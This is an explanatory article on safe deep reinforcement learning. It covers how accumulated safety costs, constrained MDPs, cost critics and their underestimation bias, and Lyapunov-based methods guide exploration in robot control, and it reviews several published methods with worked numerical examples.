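# Using accumulated safety cost to guide exploration and policy search in deep reinforcement learning

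## Rewards, safety costs and trajectories

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Deep reinforcement learning does this with neural networks. Reward is usually the agent's only feedback, but safety-guided methods add a safety cost, a non-negative number for each step that is higher when the step is less safe. The agent adds up this cost over a whole run and uses the sum, or a prediction of it, to choose what to try during learning and how to change its behaviour.

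A robot learning to run might have forward speed as its reward and the rate at which its body tips as its safety cost. Rewarding speed alone would push the robot towards ever faster gaits, even if they made it fall. The tipping cost starts to rise before a fall, while there is still time to prevent it. Fan and Li (2019), in *Safety-Guided Deep Reinforcement Learning via Online Gaussian Process Estimation*, built a method that uses a safety cost in this way by borrowing a tool that control engineers use to show that a system is stable.

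### How the agent learns

At each time step the agent observes a state (for the robot, the angles and speeds of its joints), takes an action (the torques on those joints), and receives a reward. The environment then moves to a new state, perhaps partly at random. If the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, the process is a Markov decision process. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, written π. A policy can be deterministic, giving one action for each state, or stochastic, giving probabilities over actions. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions produced by running a policy from some starting state. An episode is one run, lasting until the environment resets.

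The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards discounted. With discounting, a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37 percent of its original value. The agent aims to find the policy with the highest expected return, meaning the return averaged over all the trajectories the policy might produce.

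Most of the methods rest on the action-value function, Q. The number Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. Q obeys a consistency condition, the Bellman equation. For a deterministic policy it reads

Q(s, a) = E[ r(s, a) + γ Q(s′, π(s′)) ],

where s′ is the next state. In words, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads. This is what makes Q learnable. The agent takes one recorded step, works out the right-hand side with its current network, and adjusts the network so that the left-hand side comes closer. It need not wait for the end of the run.

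Actor-critic methods train two networks together. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates Q to guide the actor's updates. In the Bellman equation, r does not have to be a reward, so an agent that records a safety cost can train a cost critic in the same way to predict the accumulated cost that follows an action.

Fan and Li started from deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an actor-critic algorithm that Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues introduced in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (2015) for continuous actions such as torques. An agent with a handful of discrete actions can compute Q for each and take the best, but torques have too many possible values for this. Even if each joint of a seven-jointed arm had only three settings, the agent would have to compare 2,187 combinations at every step. DDPG instead trains a deterministic policy by following the gradient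 of the critic. Because the critic is a differentiable network, the algorithm can compute which small change to an action would raise Q, then adjust the policy's weights to shift its output in that direction. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state and would discover little, so DDPG adds random noise to its actions during training. It also stores past steps in a large replay buffer and learns from random samples of them. Slowly updated copies of both networks supply the critic's targets, because the critic tends to diverge when its targets depend on its own latest output.

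Reusing old data in this way makes DDPG an off-policy algorithm. An on-policy algorithm learns only from data produced by its current policy, so it needs new data whenever the policy changes. DDPG can use older data because, for a deterministic policy, the expectation in the Bellman equation is only over the environment's response. Steps produced by an outdated policy or by noise still provide good evidence about that response. Fan and Li chose DDPG because it can reuse the same stored experience to train both the reward estimate and the cost estimate. Reuse also helps when safety matters, because the agent can learn from an unsafe step many times without repeating it.

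Learning is no longer guaranteed to converge when the critics are neural networks. Lillicrap and colleagues found that the critic's estimates of return became less accurate on harder tasks, although the policies were often still good. An agent can still perform well with a somewhat inaccurate reward critic, but errors of the same size in a cost critic might lead it to treat a dangerous action as safe.

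### The constrained problem

The simplest way to use a safety cost would be to subtract it from the reward. But then somebody has to fix an exchange rate between, say, metres travelled and falls, and a high enough speed will buy any number of falls. The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), for which the literature usually cites Eitan Altman's 1999 book, keeps the two apart and puts a limit on the cost:

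maximise over π  E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

subject to  E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d.

Here c(s, a) is the safety cost of taking action a in state s, the sums run over the steps t of a trajectory, and d is the cost budget. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected accumulated cost stays within d. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) see this separation of reward and cost as a safeguard, because the agent cannot pursue high reward through harmful behaviour. A problem can also have several costs, each with its own limit, as in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025).

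*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard formalism for research on safe exploration. *SGPC* (2026), an off-policy method, still uses this formalism, starting from a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) with one Q function for reward and another for cost.

The constraint applies only to the average cost, so individual runs can exceed the budget. Suppose the budget is 10 and a policy incurs no cost in nine runs out of ten and a cost of 100 in the tenth. Its expected cost is 10, so it satisfies the constraint. Ruling out runs like the tenth requires a stricter condition. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes several, including one that requires the accumulated cost to stay within the budget with probability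 1. Such conditions usually give safer behaviour but lower reward.

Fan and Li's problem differs from the CMDP in one respect. They call a policy safe if its accumulated cost stays below a threshold, but they point out that nobody may know the right threshold beforehand, so their agent tries to keep the cost as low as possible. (They also write the cost as a negative number, to be maximised. With the sign reversed it is the c used above.)

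### Why exploration is dangerous

An agent has to explore to find actions better than the best one it knows, which means taking actions whose consequences it does not understand well. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) identifies this as the source of danger in exploration. In a video game the worst outcome is a lost score, but a robot helicopter may fly into the ground. Badly chosen actions can also trap the agent in a state that it cannot leave. This damages the learning as well as the machine because, as Wachi and colleagues note, conventional algorithms assume that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other.

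Common exploration rules don't take danger into account. Some occasionally pick a random action, and others treat whatever is unfamiliar as promising. DDPG's noise perturbs the torques in the same way whether the robot is standing firmly or about to fall. Amodei and colleagues add that cleverer exploration could do more harm than random noise, because an agent that consistently pursues a bad plan over many steps gets further into trouble than one that moves at random.

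Engineers usually hard-code an override, such as making the helicopter climb whenever it comes too near the ground. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them, but it is much less promising for an agent that runs a power grid. Engineers can also train the agent in simulation, where crashes do no harm, and most training does happen there. Ray, Achiam and Amodei expected that to change because some things, such as human behaviour, are hard to simulate. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of test environments for constrained agents, gives the example of a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having to experience them.

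That example also shows the central difficulty of cost guidance. A cost critic learns from recorded costs, so it can learn little about accidents until the agent has come close to one. The agent therefore needs something beyond its own trial and error, whether a safe demonstration, a simulator, a cautious fallback policy, or a cost that rises well before the disaster. According to Wendl and colleagues, the way methods incorporate such prior knowledge is a key reason why those with safety guarantees have been hard to scale and why scalable ones typically fail to keep the agent safe as it learns.

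### Safety during training and safety afterwards

An agent can wreck robots during training and still end up with a safe policy. Let J(π) be the expected accumulated cost of policy π, d the cost limit, and π₁, π₂, …, π_N the policies the agent uses in successive training episodes. Deployment safety requires only that the deployed policy satisfy J(π) ≤ d, whereas training-time safety requires J(πₙ) ≤ d for every n. Wendl and colleagues treat training-time safety as central to safe exploration, where an agent may perform poorly while it learns but must not behave unsafely.

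The usual way of reporting results can hide how safely an agent behaved during training. Lillicrap and colleagues periodically tested their policies without exploration noise, which is a sensible way to measure how good a policy has become. But the agent acted with noise during training, and a curve of noise-free test scores does not show how often it fell. A measure of training-time safety has to include every step the agent took. The cost rate in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) does this by dividing the sum of all costs during training by the number of steps.

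Methods that limit accumulated cost have mostly offered safety at deployment. In the survey by Wachi and colleagues, the algorithms that guarantee safety during training typically limit the cost of each step, whereas those that limit accumulated cost usually aim for safety after convergence and only encourage it before. In the survey's table, only one of the online algorithms (those that learn by interacting with the environment) that limit expected accumulated cost guarantees safety during training, and Wendl and colleagues describe it as suited to small problems with a finite table of states. Of the eight online algorithms that limit the cost of every step with certainty, under a fixed threshold, seven guarantee safety during training.

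*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested several algorithms on navigation tasks from Safety Gym. TRPO-Lagrangian and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which take the cost budget into account, repeatedly broke the constraint, especially early in training. So did a third algorithm that ignored safety. Fan and Li had credited CPO with obtaining safe policies during training, but these results suggest that was too generous, at least for the early episodes.

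One way to avoid violations during training entirely is to learn offline from a fixed set of recorded data. The agent does not act in the world until training is over, so it cannot explore, and this approach requires enough existing data.

### Whole trajectories or single states

Safety can also be defined for single states or actions. The designer forbids the agent from entering states deemed unsafe, or sets a maximum cost for each step. A human overseer who vetoes bad actions enforces this kind of rule, as does a "shield", a program that blocks them automatically. Fan and Li preferred to judge the whole trajectory, which they argue is often the more natural unit in robot exploration, portfolio planning and resource allocation. For example, a long run of modest losses can ruin a portfolio even though one day's loss seldom does.

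Their more practical argument concerns continuous spaces. They tested their method on the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner whose state consists of 17 continuous numbers. Nobody can list the unsafe combinations, and when the environment is unknown, nobody can work out the boundary between safe and unsafe either. An accumulated cost needs no such boundary, because the agent can run a policy, add up the costs it incurs, and compare the total with another policy's. This argument is persuasive up to a point. An accumulated cost makes danger easier to describe, but the designer still has to write a cost for every state and action. A formula that is easy to write, such as one based on how fast the body rotates, is only a proxy for falling, the event that matters.

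The other reason to accumulate costs is to take recovery into account. Suppose the robot's costs at each step are 1, 4, 1, 0, 0 in one run and 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 in another. At the second step, the robot is leaning equally far in both runs. A rule about single states must treat the two alike, and if it forbids the lean, it also prevents the agent from learning how to recover from one. The accumulated cost from that step onwards is 5 in the run where the robot regains its balance and 54 in the run where it falls. A low total therefore requires the agent to be able to return from risky states. Fan and Li connect this ability with asymptotic stability, the control theory term for a system's tendency to settle back to a resting point.

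A rule about unsafe states and a limit on accumulated cost can each be converted into the other. Wachi and colleagues show that the rule becomes a limit on accumulated cost if the cost is 1 in every unsafe state and 0 elsewhere, so that the undiscounted sum counts unsafe steps. The probability of entering an unsafe state cannot exceed the expected count, so limiting the expected count to 0.05 keeps that probability at or below 5 percent. Conversely, if the agent tracks how much of its budget remains, a limit on the whole run becomes a limit on the next step. With a budget of 10 and 7 already used, a step with a cost of 4 is not allowed, though it would have been at the start.

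A sum of costs cannot distinguish many small costs from one large one. A budget of 50 allows fifty slight wobbles of cost 1 each, but it also allows a single step of cost 50, which may be a crash, unless the designer has set the cost of a crash above the entire budget. Discounting makes this worse. With γ = 0.99, a cost at step 500 counts for less than 1 percent of its full value when measured from the start of the run, so a policy that reliably ends in disaster can still have a low total cost if the disaster comes late.

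## Scoring violations and predicting the cost to come

An agent guided by accumulated cost uses both the cost of the current step and a forecast of the cost still to come. A designer usually writes the formula for the step's cost. The forecast comes from the cost critic, which the agent trains as it learns and which tends to underestimate future cost.

### What to count and how to add it up

Suppose a robot can reach its goal by two routes. The short route has a return of 6 but runs past a ledge for four steps, and at each of those steps the robot has a 5 percent chance of putting a wheel over the edge. Each such violation has a cost of 1, so the expected cost is 4 × 0.05 = 0.2. The long route avoids the ledge and has a return of 2 and a cost of 0.

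If the budget for expected cost is 0.25, the agent should take the short route. If the budget is 0.1, it can't take that route every time, but it can take it with probability one half, which gives an expected cost of exactly 0.1 and a return of 4. This policy satisfies the constraint, even though passing the ledge is as dangerous as before.

A designer who worries about the bad runs can limit the tail of the distribution instead of its mean. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the average cost of the worst fraction α of runs. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* defines it in two steps. The value at risk is the cost that marks off the worst runs, VaR_α(Z) = F⁻¹(1 − α), where Z is the cost of a run and F(z) is the probability that Z is at most z. Then

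CVaR_α(Z) = E[ Z | Z ≥ VaR_α(Z) ].

When many runs tie at the threshold, the usual convention counts only as many of them as are needed to make up the fraction α. At α = 1, CVaR is the mean. On the short route, about 81 percent of runs cost nothing, 17 percent cost 1 and a little over 1 percent cost 2 or more, so the worst tenth costs 1.15 on average. The short route therefore meets a budget of 0.25 on the mean cost, but not on the average cost of the worst tenth. Choosing the route by coin toss hardly helps, since the worst tenth of runs would still cost 1.0 on average.

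Discounting can also change the safety judgment. With γ = 0.99 and the ledge 200 steps away, the expected cost falls from 0.2 to about 0.03. An undiscounted sum avoids this, but it can grow without limit if the run never ends.

The cost in this example is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, so its sum is the number of violations. But it stays at 0 until the wheel is over the edge. A robot that passes the ledge ten times has a 13 percent chance of no violation, and its records would then not show that the two routes differ in safety. A graded cost, such as closeness to the ledge, gives a signal on every pass, but the budget is then no longer a limit on the number of violations. A robot that moves slowly beside the ledge without incident accumulates a large cost, and someone has to decide how much closeness to allow.

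### Unsafe steps in a row

When each unsafe step is flagged with a cost of 1, ten consecutive unsafe steps and ten scattered ones both total 10. *Revisiting Safe Exploration* argues that long stays in a forbidden zone usually do more damage than brief ones, and that an agent gathers better evidence about where the boundary lies by crossing it briefly. The paper proposes a metric called expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC), which scores each run by dividing its longest unbroken series of unsafe steps by the length of the run. In a run of 50 steps, ten consecutive unsafe steps score 0.2 and ten isolated ones score 0.02. EMCC takes the highest score in each rollout (the batch of runs that an algorithm collects between updates) and averages these maxima over the rollouts. The paper reports EMCC separately for each third of training and averages only the highest tenth of the maxima to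 show the worst behaviour.

One test of EMCC used a small navigation task in which the agent's goal is to get near the centre of a forbidden circle. At the hardest level, CPO and worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC), an algorithm that limits the CVaR of cost instead of its mean, had the same cost rate over training, 0.11 per step. In the last third of training, however, EMCC was 0.20 for CPO and 0.50 for WCSAC, which means that in WCSAC's worst rollouts a single unsafe stretch took up about half the run.

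Other comparisons in the paper are less convincing. On a Safety-Gymnasium task, the off-policy algorithm SAC-Lag had twice the cost rate of TRPO-Lagrangian, 0.33 against 0.17, but a much lower EMCC, 0.26 against 0.77 in the middle third. The paper treats SAC-Lag's exploration as the safer of the two. But TRPO-Lagrangian collected 20 runs per rollout on this task and SAC-Lag only one, and the maximum of 20 runs will usually exceed the score of a single run even if the agents behave alike. (The comparison of CPO with WCSAC survives this objection, because CPO had the lower score despite its larger rollouts.)

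EMCC has to be read alongside the total cost, because a clearly unsafe policy can also have a low EMCC. In the circle task, TRPO-Lagrangian learned to drive straight through the forbidden zone by the shortest path. This took about nine of the 50 steps, which gives a low EMCC of about 0.18, but it broke the cost limit of 5 in nearly every run.

### Searching for a denser cost

Flags perform worst when the budget is zero. A non-negative cost can average zero only if practically every run has zero cost, so at this budget a limit on the mean is as strict as a limit on every step. In *AutoCost*, He, Zhao and Liu (2023) trained two constrained learners, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, on Safety Gym navigation tasks. PPO-Lagrangian subtracts cost from reward with a weight that rises while the agent is over budget. Both learners brought their average cost down to about 0.5 when that was the budget, but with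 a budget of 0 they kept violating the constraint even after training had settled.

He and colleagues first tried budgets below zero, which no policy can meet. At −1, CPO stopped violating, because every update now had to reduce cost, but its reward fell sharply. PPO-Lagrangian behaved much as it had at zero. They then changed the cost. The original cost was zero everywhere outside a hazard, and they replaced it with a charge for every step that took the robot closer to one:

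c(sₜ) = max( D(sₜ₋₁) − D(sₜ), 0 ),

where D is the distance to the nearest hazard. Under this cost CPO soon avoided all violations but earned little reward, while PPO-Lagrangian came close to zero violations and still performed its task well. Without the max, the formula failed for both learners. Moving away from a hazard then produced a negative cost, which could cancel the charge for approaching another.

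Since none of their hand-made costs worked well with both learners, He and colleagues automated the search. Each candidate cost is a neural network with 41 parameters that takes the robot's obstacle sensor readings as input and outputs an extra non-negative cost to add to the original. An evolutionary algorithm starts with 50 random candidates and trains a CPO agent and a PPO-Lagrangian agent under each. It keeps the 10% of candidates whose agents violate the original constraint least, randomly alters their parameters to produce the next generation, and repeats. Once more than 10% of the candidates lead to zero violations, it keeps the ones among them whose agents earn the most reward.

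The winning cost brought both PPO-Lagrangian and CPO to zero violations in the training environment and in three others with a different task or type of obstacle, over five repetitions. It also worked with a wheeled robot. With a four-legged robot, only PPO-Lagrangian succeeded, because CPO never learned anything useful there, with or without the extra cost. Reward was lower than with the original cost.

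He and colleagues found that the winning cost is high just outside a hazard, so it acts as a safety margin. Neither learner brought the combined cost down to its budget of zero, but the remaining cost came from entering the margin, and the true cost fell to zero. A hand-made margin three times the normal size also eliminated violations, but it gave less reward and required exact distances to the hazards.

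This success applies only to the policies at the end of training. Each generation of the search required a hundred training runs in which the agents were free to hit things, so the method is suited to a simulator.

### Measuring the area around an unsafe state

A robot with a flag cost has to collide many times near the same obstacle before its critic learns which nearby states are dangerous. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties*, Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues (2023) tried to replace some of those collisions with knowledge that engineers already have. An engineer writes rules such as "if there is an obstacle close in front, do not drive forward". Each rule covers a region of states. This one covers every state in which the forward sensor gives a very short distance, whatever the other sensors detect and wherever the goal is. The violation metric is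 the fraction of that region in which the current policy would break the rule.

To estimate the violation, the program draws random states from the region, feeds them to the policy network and counts the forbidden actions, without the robot having to visit those states. If the policy would drive forward in 81 of 100 sampled states, the estimated violation is 81 percent. Verification software took about 157 seconds to compute the exact fraction, while sampling 100 states took about 0.05 seconds, with an average error of 0.69 percent. When the robot collides, the program adds a rule against taking the same action in the surrounding area, which covers situations that the engineers missed.

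During training, the program subtracts the violation from the reward and uses no cost critic. Marchesini and colleagues tested the resulting policies on an unfamiliar course whose obstacles the robot could pass through at a cost. The best of these policies from each of ten training runs averaged 7.7 goals at a cost of 17.9. Policies trained with a penalty for actual collisions reached 6.4 goals at a cost of 25.5. A Lagrangian method was about as safe as the violation metric, with a cost of 18.2, but reached only 2.5 goals. With no safety term, the robot reached 10.0 goals at a cost of 52.0.

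The metric clearly improved on the collision penalty here. But because it has no budget, it brings back the problem of the exchange rate between reward and safety. It also depends on engineers who understand the task. Rules for a simulated drone were hard to write by hand, and Marchesini and colleagues used only the automatic ones. They had not tested the method with camera images, where it is much less obvious what "the area around a state" would be.

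### Costs inferred from preferences

Some safety requirements are hard to write as formulas or rules. For example, a passenger may be able to say which of two car rides was safer without being able to score every swerve. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) learn a cost function from such comparisons and from labels that mark each trajectory as safe or unsafe.

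The standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into the probability of a choice. If Ĉ(τ) is the inferred cost of trajectory τ, the probability that a person prefers τ₁ to τ₂ is

P(τ₁ preferred to τ₂) = 1 / ( 1 + exp( Ĉ(τ₁) − Ĉ(τ₂) ) ).

The probability is one half when the two costs are equal, and it approaches 1 as τ₁'s cost falls further below τ₂'s. Training adjusts Ĉ until the model assigns high probability to the choices people made. The safety labels set the zero point, so that safe trajectories score below 0 and unsafe ones above.

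Comparisons can rank trajectories by cost, but checking a budget on the mean also requires the size of each cost. Suppose three trajectories have true costs of 0, 10 and 100 and the budget is 20. Inferred scores of −2, −1 and 1, where a positive score means over budget, rank the trajectories correctly and identify the one that exceeds the budget. The mean score is −0.67, so a policy that produces the three equally often appears to be within its budget, although its true mean cost is 36.7. Li, Ruan and Geng argue that this kind of error is common because true costs have long tails. For example, a robot that has just hit one obstacle is likely to be in a bad position for the next few steps and may hit others.

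Their remedy is a "dead zone" above the threshold. Training pushes the scores of unsafe trajectories above some positive number δ rather than just above 0. If that moves the third score from 1 to 4, the mean becomes 0.33 and the policy is correctly classified as unsafe. The table gives the true costs of the trained policies on three navigation tasks. The agent in the third column had access to the true cost function, while the others had to infer it.

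| Task | Budget | True cost function known | Standard Bradley-Terry | With dead zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 20 | 20.7 | 27.0 | 18.5 |
| Push | 35 | 36.2 | 41.9 | 34.9 |
| Button | 40 | 38.3 | 50.8 | 37.5 |

On Goal, the agent with the dead zone earned almost as much reward as the agent given the true cost (23.4 against 23.5), but on Push it earned about a third less (3.2 against 4.8). A δ of 1 worked best, while 2 made the agents too cautious. During policy training the algorithm therefore keeps adjusting δ until the model classifies about as many trajectories as unsafe as people do. The method assumes that human judgements contain no mistakes or inconsistencies, which is a strong assumption for comparisons of car rides.

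### The cost critic

A cost function scores a step after the agent has taken it. To choose well beforehand, the agent needs a prediction. The cost critic, Q_C(s, a), supplies it. It has the same Bellman equation as the reward critic, with cost in place of reward, and learns in the same way. For a recorded step from s to s′ with cost c, its training target is

y = c + γ Q̄_C(s′, π(s′)),

where Q̄_C is the slowly updated copy of the critic. Fan and Li's method includes a critic of this kind, which they call the Guard Network.

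Repeated updates spread the estimated cost of a violation back to the steps that led up to it. Suppose a corridor has five steps, and the last one always causes a violation of cost 1. Suppose also that γ is 0.9, every estimate starts at 0, and each update moves an estimate all the way to its target. After the first pass over the recorded steps, in the order in which they happened, only the last step has a new estimate, 1. On the second pass, the fourth step has a target of 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The third step gets an estimate of 0.81 on the third pass, and after five passes the first step has an estimate of 0.66. The agent now predicts a future cost when it enters the corridor, although entering has no cost in itself. A replay buffer lets the agent make all five passes over the same recorded steps, so it can learn this from a single violation.

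The target uses the action that the current policy would take in s′. If the policy learns to turn back at the fourth step, the targets for the earlier steps fall, and so does the predicted cost at the entrance. This drop is correct, because a policy that turns back in time is safe at the entrance. But the decision to turn back is based on the critic's own estimates, which introduces bias.

### Why the estimates come out too low

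A policy that tries to reduce cost picks actions with low estimated costs. Some of these actions do have low costs, but the critic has underestimated the costs of others. Suppose that two actions both have a true cost of 1 and that the critic's estimate of each is off by +0.5 or −0.5, independently and with equal probability. The four equally likely pairs of estimates are (0.5, 0.5), (0.5, 1.5), (1.5, 0.5) and (1.5, 1.5). The lower estimates in these pairs are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, which average 0.75. The estimate for each action is correct on average, but the estimate for the chosen action is too low by an average of 0.25. With ten such actions, the lowest estimate averages almost exactly 0.5.

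The Bellman target then passes the error back along the trajectory. The estimate for the chosen action at s′ becomes part of the target for the step before, where the policy again selects the lowest estimate. In the extreme case, where every step of an endless run adds a new shortfall of 0.25 and γ = 0.99, the total shortfall would approach 25, a budget often used in Safety Gym experiments.

Reward critics have the opposite bias. They overestimate return because the policy picks the actions with the highest estimates. The agent eventually corrects both errors by trying the actions and recording the results, but it corrects an underestimated cost by committing a violation. Overestimating a cost is less dangerous, but the error can last much longer because an agent that avoids the action never collects the data that would lower the estimate.

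Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, measured the bias in CPO and in PID Lagrangian, a Lagrangian method with a more responsive rule for adjusting the weight on cost. They compared the critic's estimate with the average cost of 1,000 episodes under the current policy. Both algorithms consistently underestimated cost throughout training in every environment reported. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the selection effect, which operates when the agent is over budget and its updates are meant to lower the estimated cost. That explanation fits Q-learning well, because its target contains an explicit minimum over actions. But CPO and PID Lagrangian are on-policy methods that train their critics on the current policy's own data, with no minimum in the target, so selection may not be the only cause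 of their bias.

### Making the critic more cautious

One remedy comes from TD3, a successor to DDPG that trains two reward critics and uses the lower of their estimates. For costs, the agent uses the higher one. In the example with two actions, two critics with independent errors would raise the average of the chosen estimate from 0.75 to 1.06, slightly above the true cost. Real critics learn from the same data and share many errors. If they shared all of them, the average would return to 0.75. When Gao and colleagues tested paired cost critics with PID Lagrangian on two navigation tasks, the bias shrank but did not disappear.

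A quantile critic predicts several points of the cost distribution instead of only its mean. With ten points, the first estimates the cost that 5 percent of runs stay below, the second the cost that 15 percent stay below, and so on up to 95 percent. In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) train several quantile critics for their algorithm COX-Q, pool and sort the predictions, and discard the lowest few before averaging. If the pooled predictions are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8, their mean is 2, and dropping the two lowest raises it to 2.5. The designer controls how cautious the estimate is by choosing how many predictions to drop.

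The same predictions also give an estimate of the tail. The average of the two highest, 6.5, is the CVaR at α = 0.2. Because CVaR is never lower than the mean, an agent that keeps it within the budget has some margin if the predictions are too low. WCSAC limits CVaR, and *Revisiting Safe Exploration* compared it, at α = 0.5, with SAC-Lag, which limits the mean. On three Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a budget of 25, the trained policies had average costs of 182, 57 and 265 with SAC-Lag, and 93, 42 and 75 with WCSAC. WCSAC had a lower cost on every task but never met the budget, and it lost most of the reward (on the first task the return fell from 57.5 to 1.3). These averages come from only three repetitions and ten test episodes. The tail estimate also comes from a learned critic, which has the least data about the rare, high-cost runs that determine the tail.

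Paired critics, truncation and tail estimates apply the same correction everywhere. Gao and colleagues wanted to raise the estimate only where the agent had already met danger. Their method, Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation (MICE), stores the states in which the most recent policy incurred a cost. For each new state s it finds the ten nearest stored states and computes an extra, "intrinsic" cost,

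c_I(s) = √( Σᵢ K(s, sᵢ) ),  K(s, sᵢ) = ξ / ( ‖s − sᵢ‖² + ξ ),

where ξ is 0.001. (The program first compresses the states, so that distances are quicker to compute.) K is 1 when two states coincide and drops quickly as they move apart. A state identical to ten stored ones has an intrinsic cost of 3.2, before the program rescales the values. At a distance of 0.1 from all ten the cost is about 0.95, and at a distance of 1 it is 0.1. The critic's target becomes

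y = c + β c_I + γ Q_C(s′, a′).

The weight β rises when the critic has been underestimating the true cost, as estimated from recent trajectories, and falls when the critic has been overestimating it.

Gao and colleagues added MICE to both CPO and PID Lagrangian and trained on four navigation tasks and four running tasks with a speed limit, using a cost budget of 25 and six repetitions. In their learning curves, MICE exceeded the budget much less than the other methods on the navigation tasks, with similar or higher reward. On the running tasks, its average cost stayed within the budget throughout training. It was as safe there as two methods designed to avoid violations altogether, and it earned more reward. The gap between estimated and true cost came close to zero, which paired critics had not achieved.

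Another test shows that MICE does more than make the agent more cautious overall. Gao and colleagues replaced the intrinsic cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15 in every state. Reward fell, and the constant 5 led to more violations than the constant 3. A constant adds the same amount to dangerous and harmless states, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer the harmless ones.

The theoretical guarantee is much weaker than the curves. For a policy produced by one MICE update, the expected accumulated cost is at most

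d − I + √(2φ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²,

where I is the expected discounted sum of the weighted intrinsic costs, φ limits how far one update may change the policy, and ε is the largest average change in predicted cost that the new policy's actions cause in any state. The term I makes this bound tighter than the corresponding one for CPO. But with the paper's own settings, φ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the last term equals 1,400 times ε. Even an ε of 0.1 would allow a cost of about 140 above a budget of 25.

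The proof that the critic converges to the true cost conflicts with the method's purpose. The proof requires the intrinsic cost to shrink to zero, and the formula for β does this through a factor of γⁿ after n updates. The factor is below 1 percent by about the 460th update, and it shrinks new upward corrections as well as the old weight. If the critic starts to underestimate again late in training, MICE can do almost nothing to correct it.

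MICE also can't help until violations have occurred, because its memory starts empty. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that collecting unsafe states would be prohibitively expensive in domains such as autonomous driving, and they suggest filling the memory from existing recordings.

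## Accumulated cost as a Lyapunov function

Fan and Li checked whether the cost critic's prediction falls from one step to the next, as it should if the agent is recovering from danger. They treated the prediction as a Lyapunov function, the standard tool in control engineering for proving that a system is stable.

### Energy as an example

If someone pushes a playground swing once and then leaves it alone, its total energy keeps falling because friction turns some of it into heat on every pass. The energy might be 100 joules at one high point, 80 at the next and 64 at the one after. Height and speed are harder to follow because they both rise and fall. Only a swing that hangs still has no energy, so we can tell that the swing will end up hanging still without calculating its path.

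A Lyapunov function does the same job for other systems. Suppose that a policy π moves the system from state x to state f(x, π(x)), and that x* is the target state. A continuous function V is a Lyapunov function if

V(x*) = 0,  V(x) > 0 for every other x,  and  V(f(x, π(x))) < V(x) for every other x.

If such a function exists, the target is asymptotically stable, so the system settles back to it after a small disturbance. The last inequality has to be strict because a system that never gains energy, such as a swing without friction, can still keep moving forever.

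Often V falls only in part of the state space. If it falls in every state where V is below some level, those states form a region of attraction. A run that starts in this region never leaves it and ends at the target. For a walking robot, the region would contain poses from which it can regain its balance. Engineers can therefore show that a whole run will stay in the region and reach the target by checking single steps, if they have a suitable V. Energy is a good candidate for many mechanical systems, but there is no general method for finding a suitable V.

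### What earlier methods had to assume

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) uses a Lyapunov function to let an agent explore without leaving its region of attraction. The method assumes a deterministic system and an approximate physical model of it, whose errors the agent learns from measurements. The learned model's error bars must be reliable, and a small change in state or action must have only a limited effect on the next state. The agent also needs a starting policy that already stabilises the system in some small region. The theory assumes that the Lyapunov function is given. An earlier method from the same group, *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (2016), also needs an approximate model and a Lyapunov function for that model.

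For each state on a grid, the 2017 algorithm computes the highest plausible value of V after the next step and checks that it is lower than the current value, with a margin to cover the gaps between grid points. The safe region extends to the largest value of V up to which every grid state passes. The agent then takes its next measurement where the model is most uncertain, choosing only from actions that would keep it inside the region. Berkenkamp and colleagues tested this on a simulated inverted pendulum, giving the agent a model with too low a mass and no friction. The safe region grew over 50 measurements, and the pendulum never fell. But the grid restricts the method to small systems. With 100 points per dimension, the pendulum's two dimensions need 10,000 states, and the half-cheetah's 17 would need 10³⁴.

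Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, applied Lyapunov functions to CMDPs. Their function L is an upper limit on the expected cost still to come. They assumed that every run ends within a fixed number of steps and that the agent starts with a baseline policy that meets the budget d. L has to be zero at the end of a run and at most d at the start. In between, it has to satisfy

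L(s) ≥ c(s) + E[ L(s′) ]

when the agent follows the baseline policy. In words, L must fall by at least the cost of the step, on average. If a new policy satisfies the same inequality in every state, adding up the falls along a run shows that its expected accumulated cost is at most L at the start, and so at most d. The agent can therefore change its policy one state at a time and still meet a limit on the whole run.

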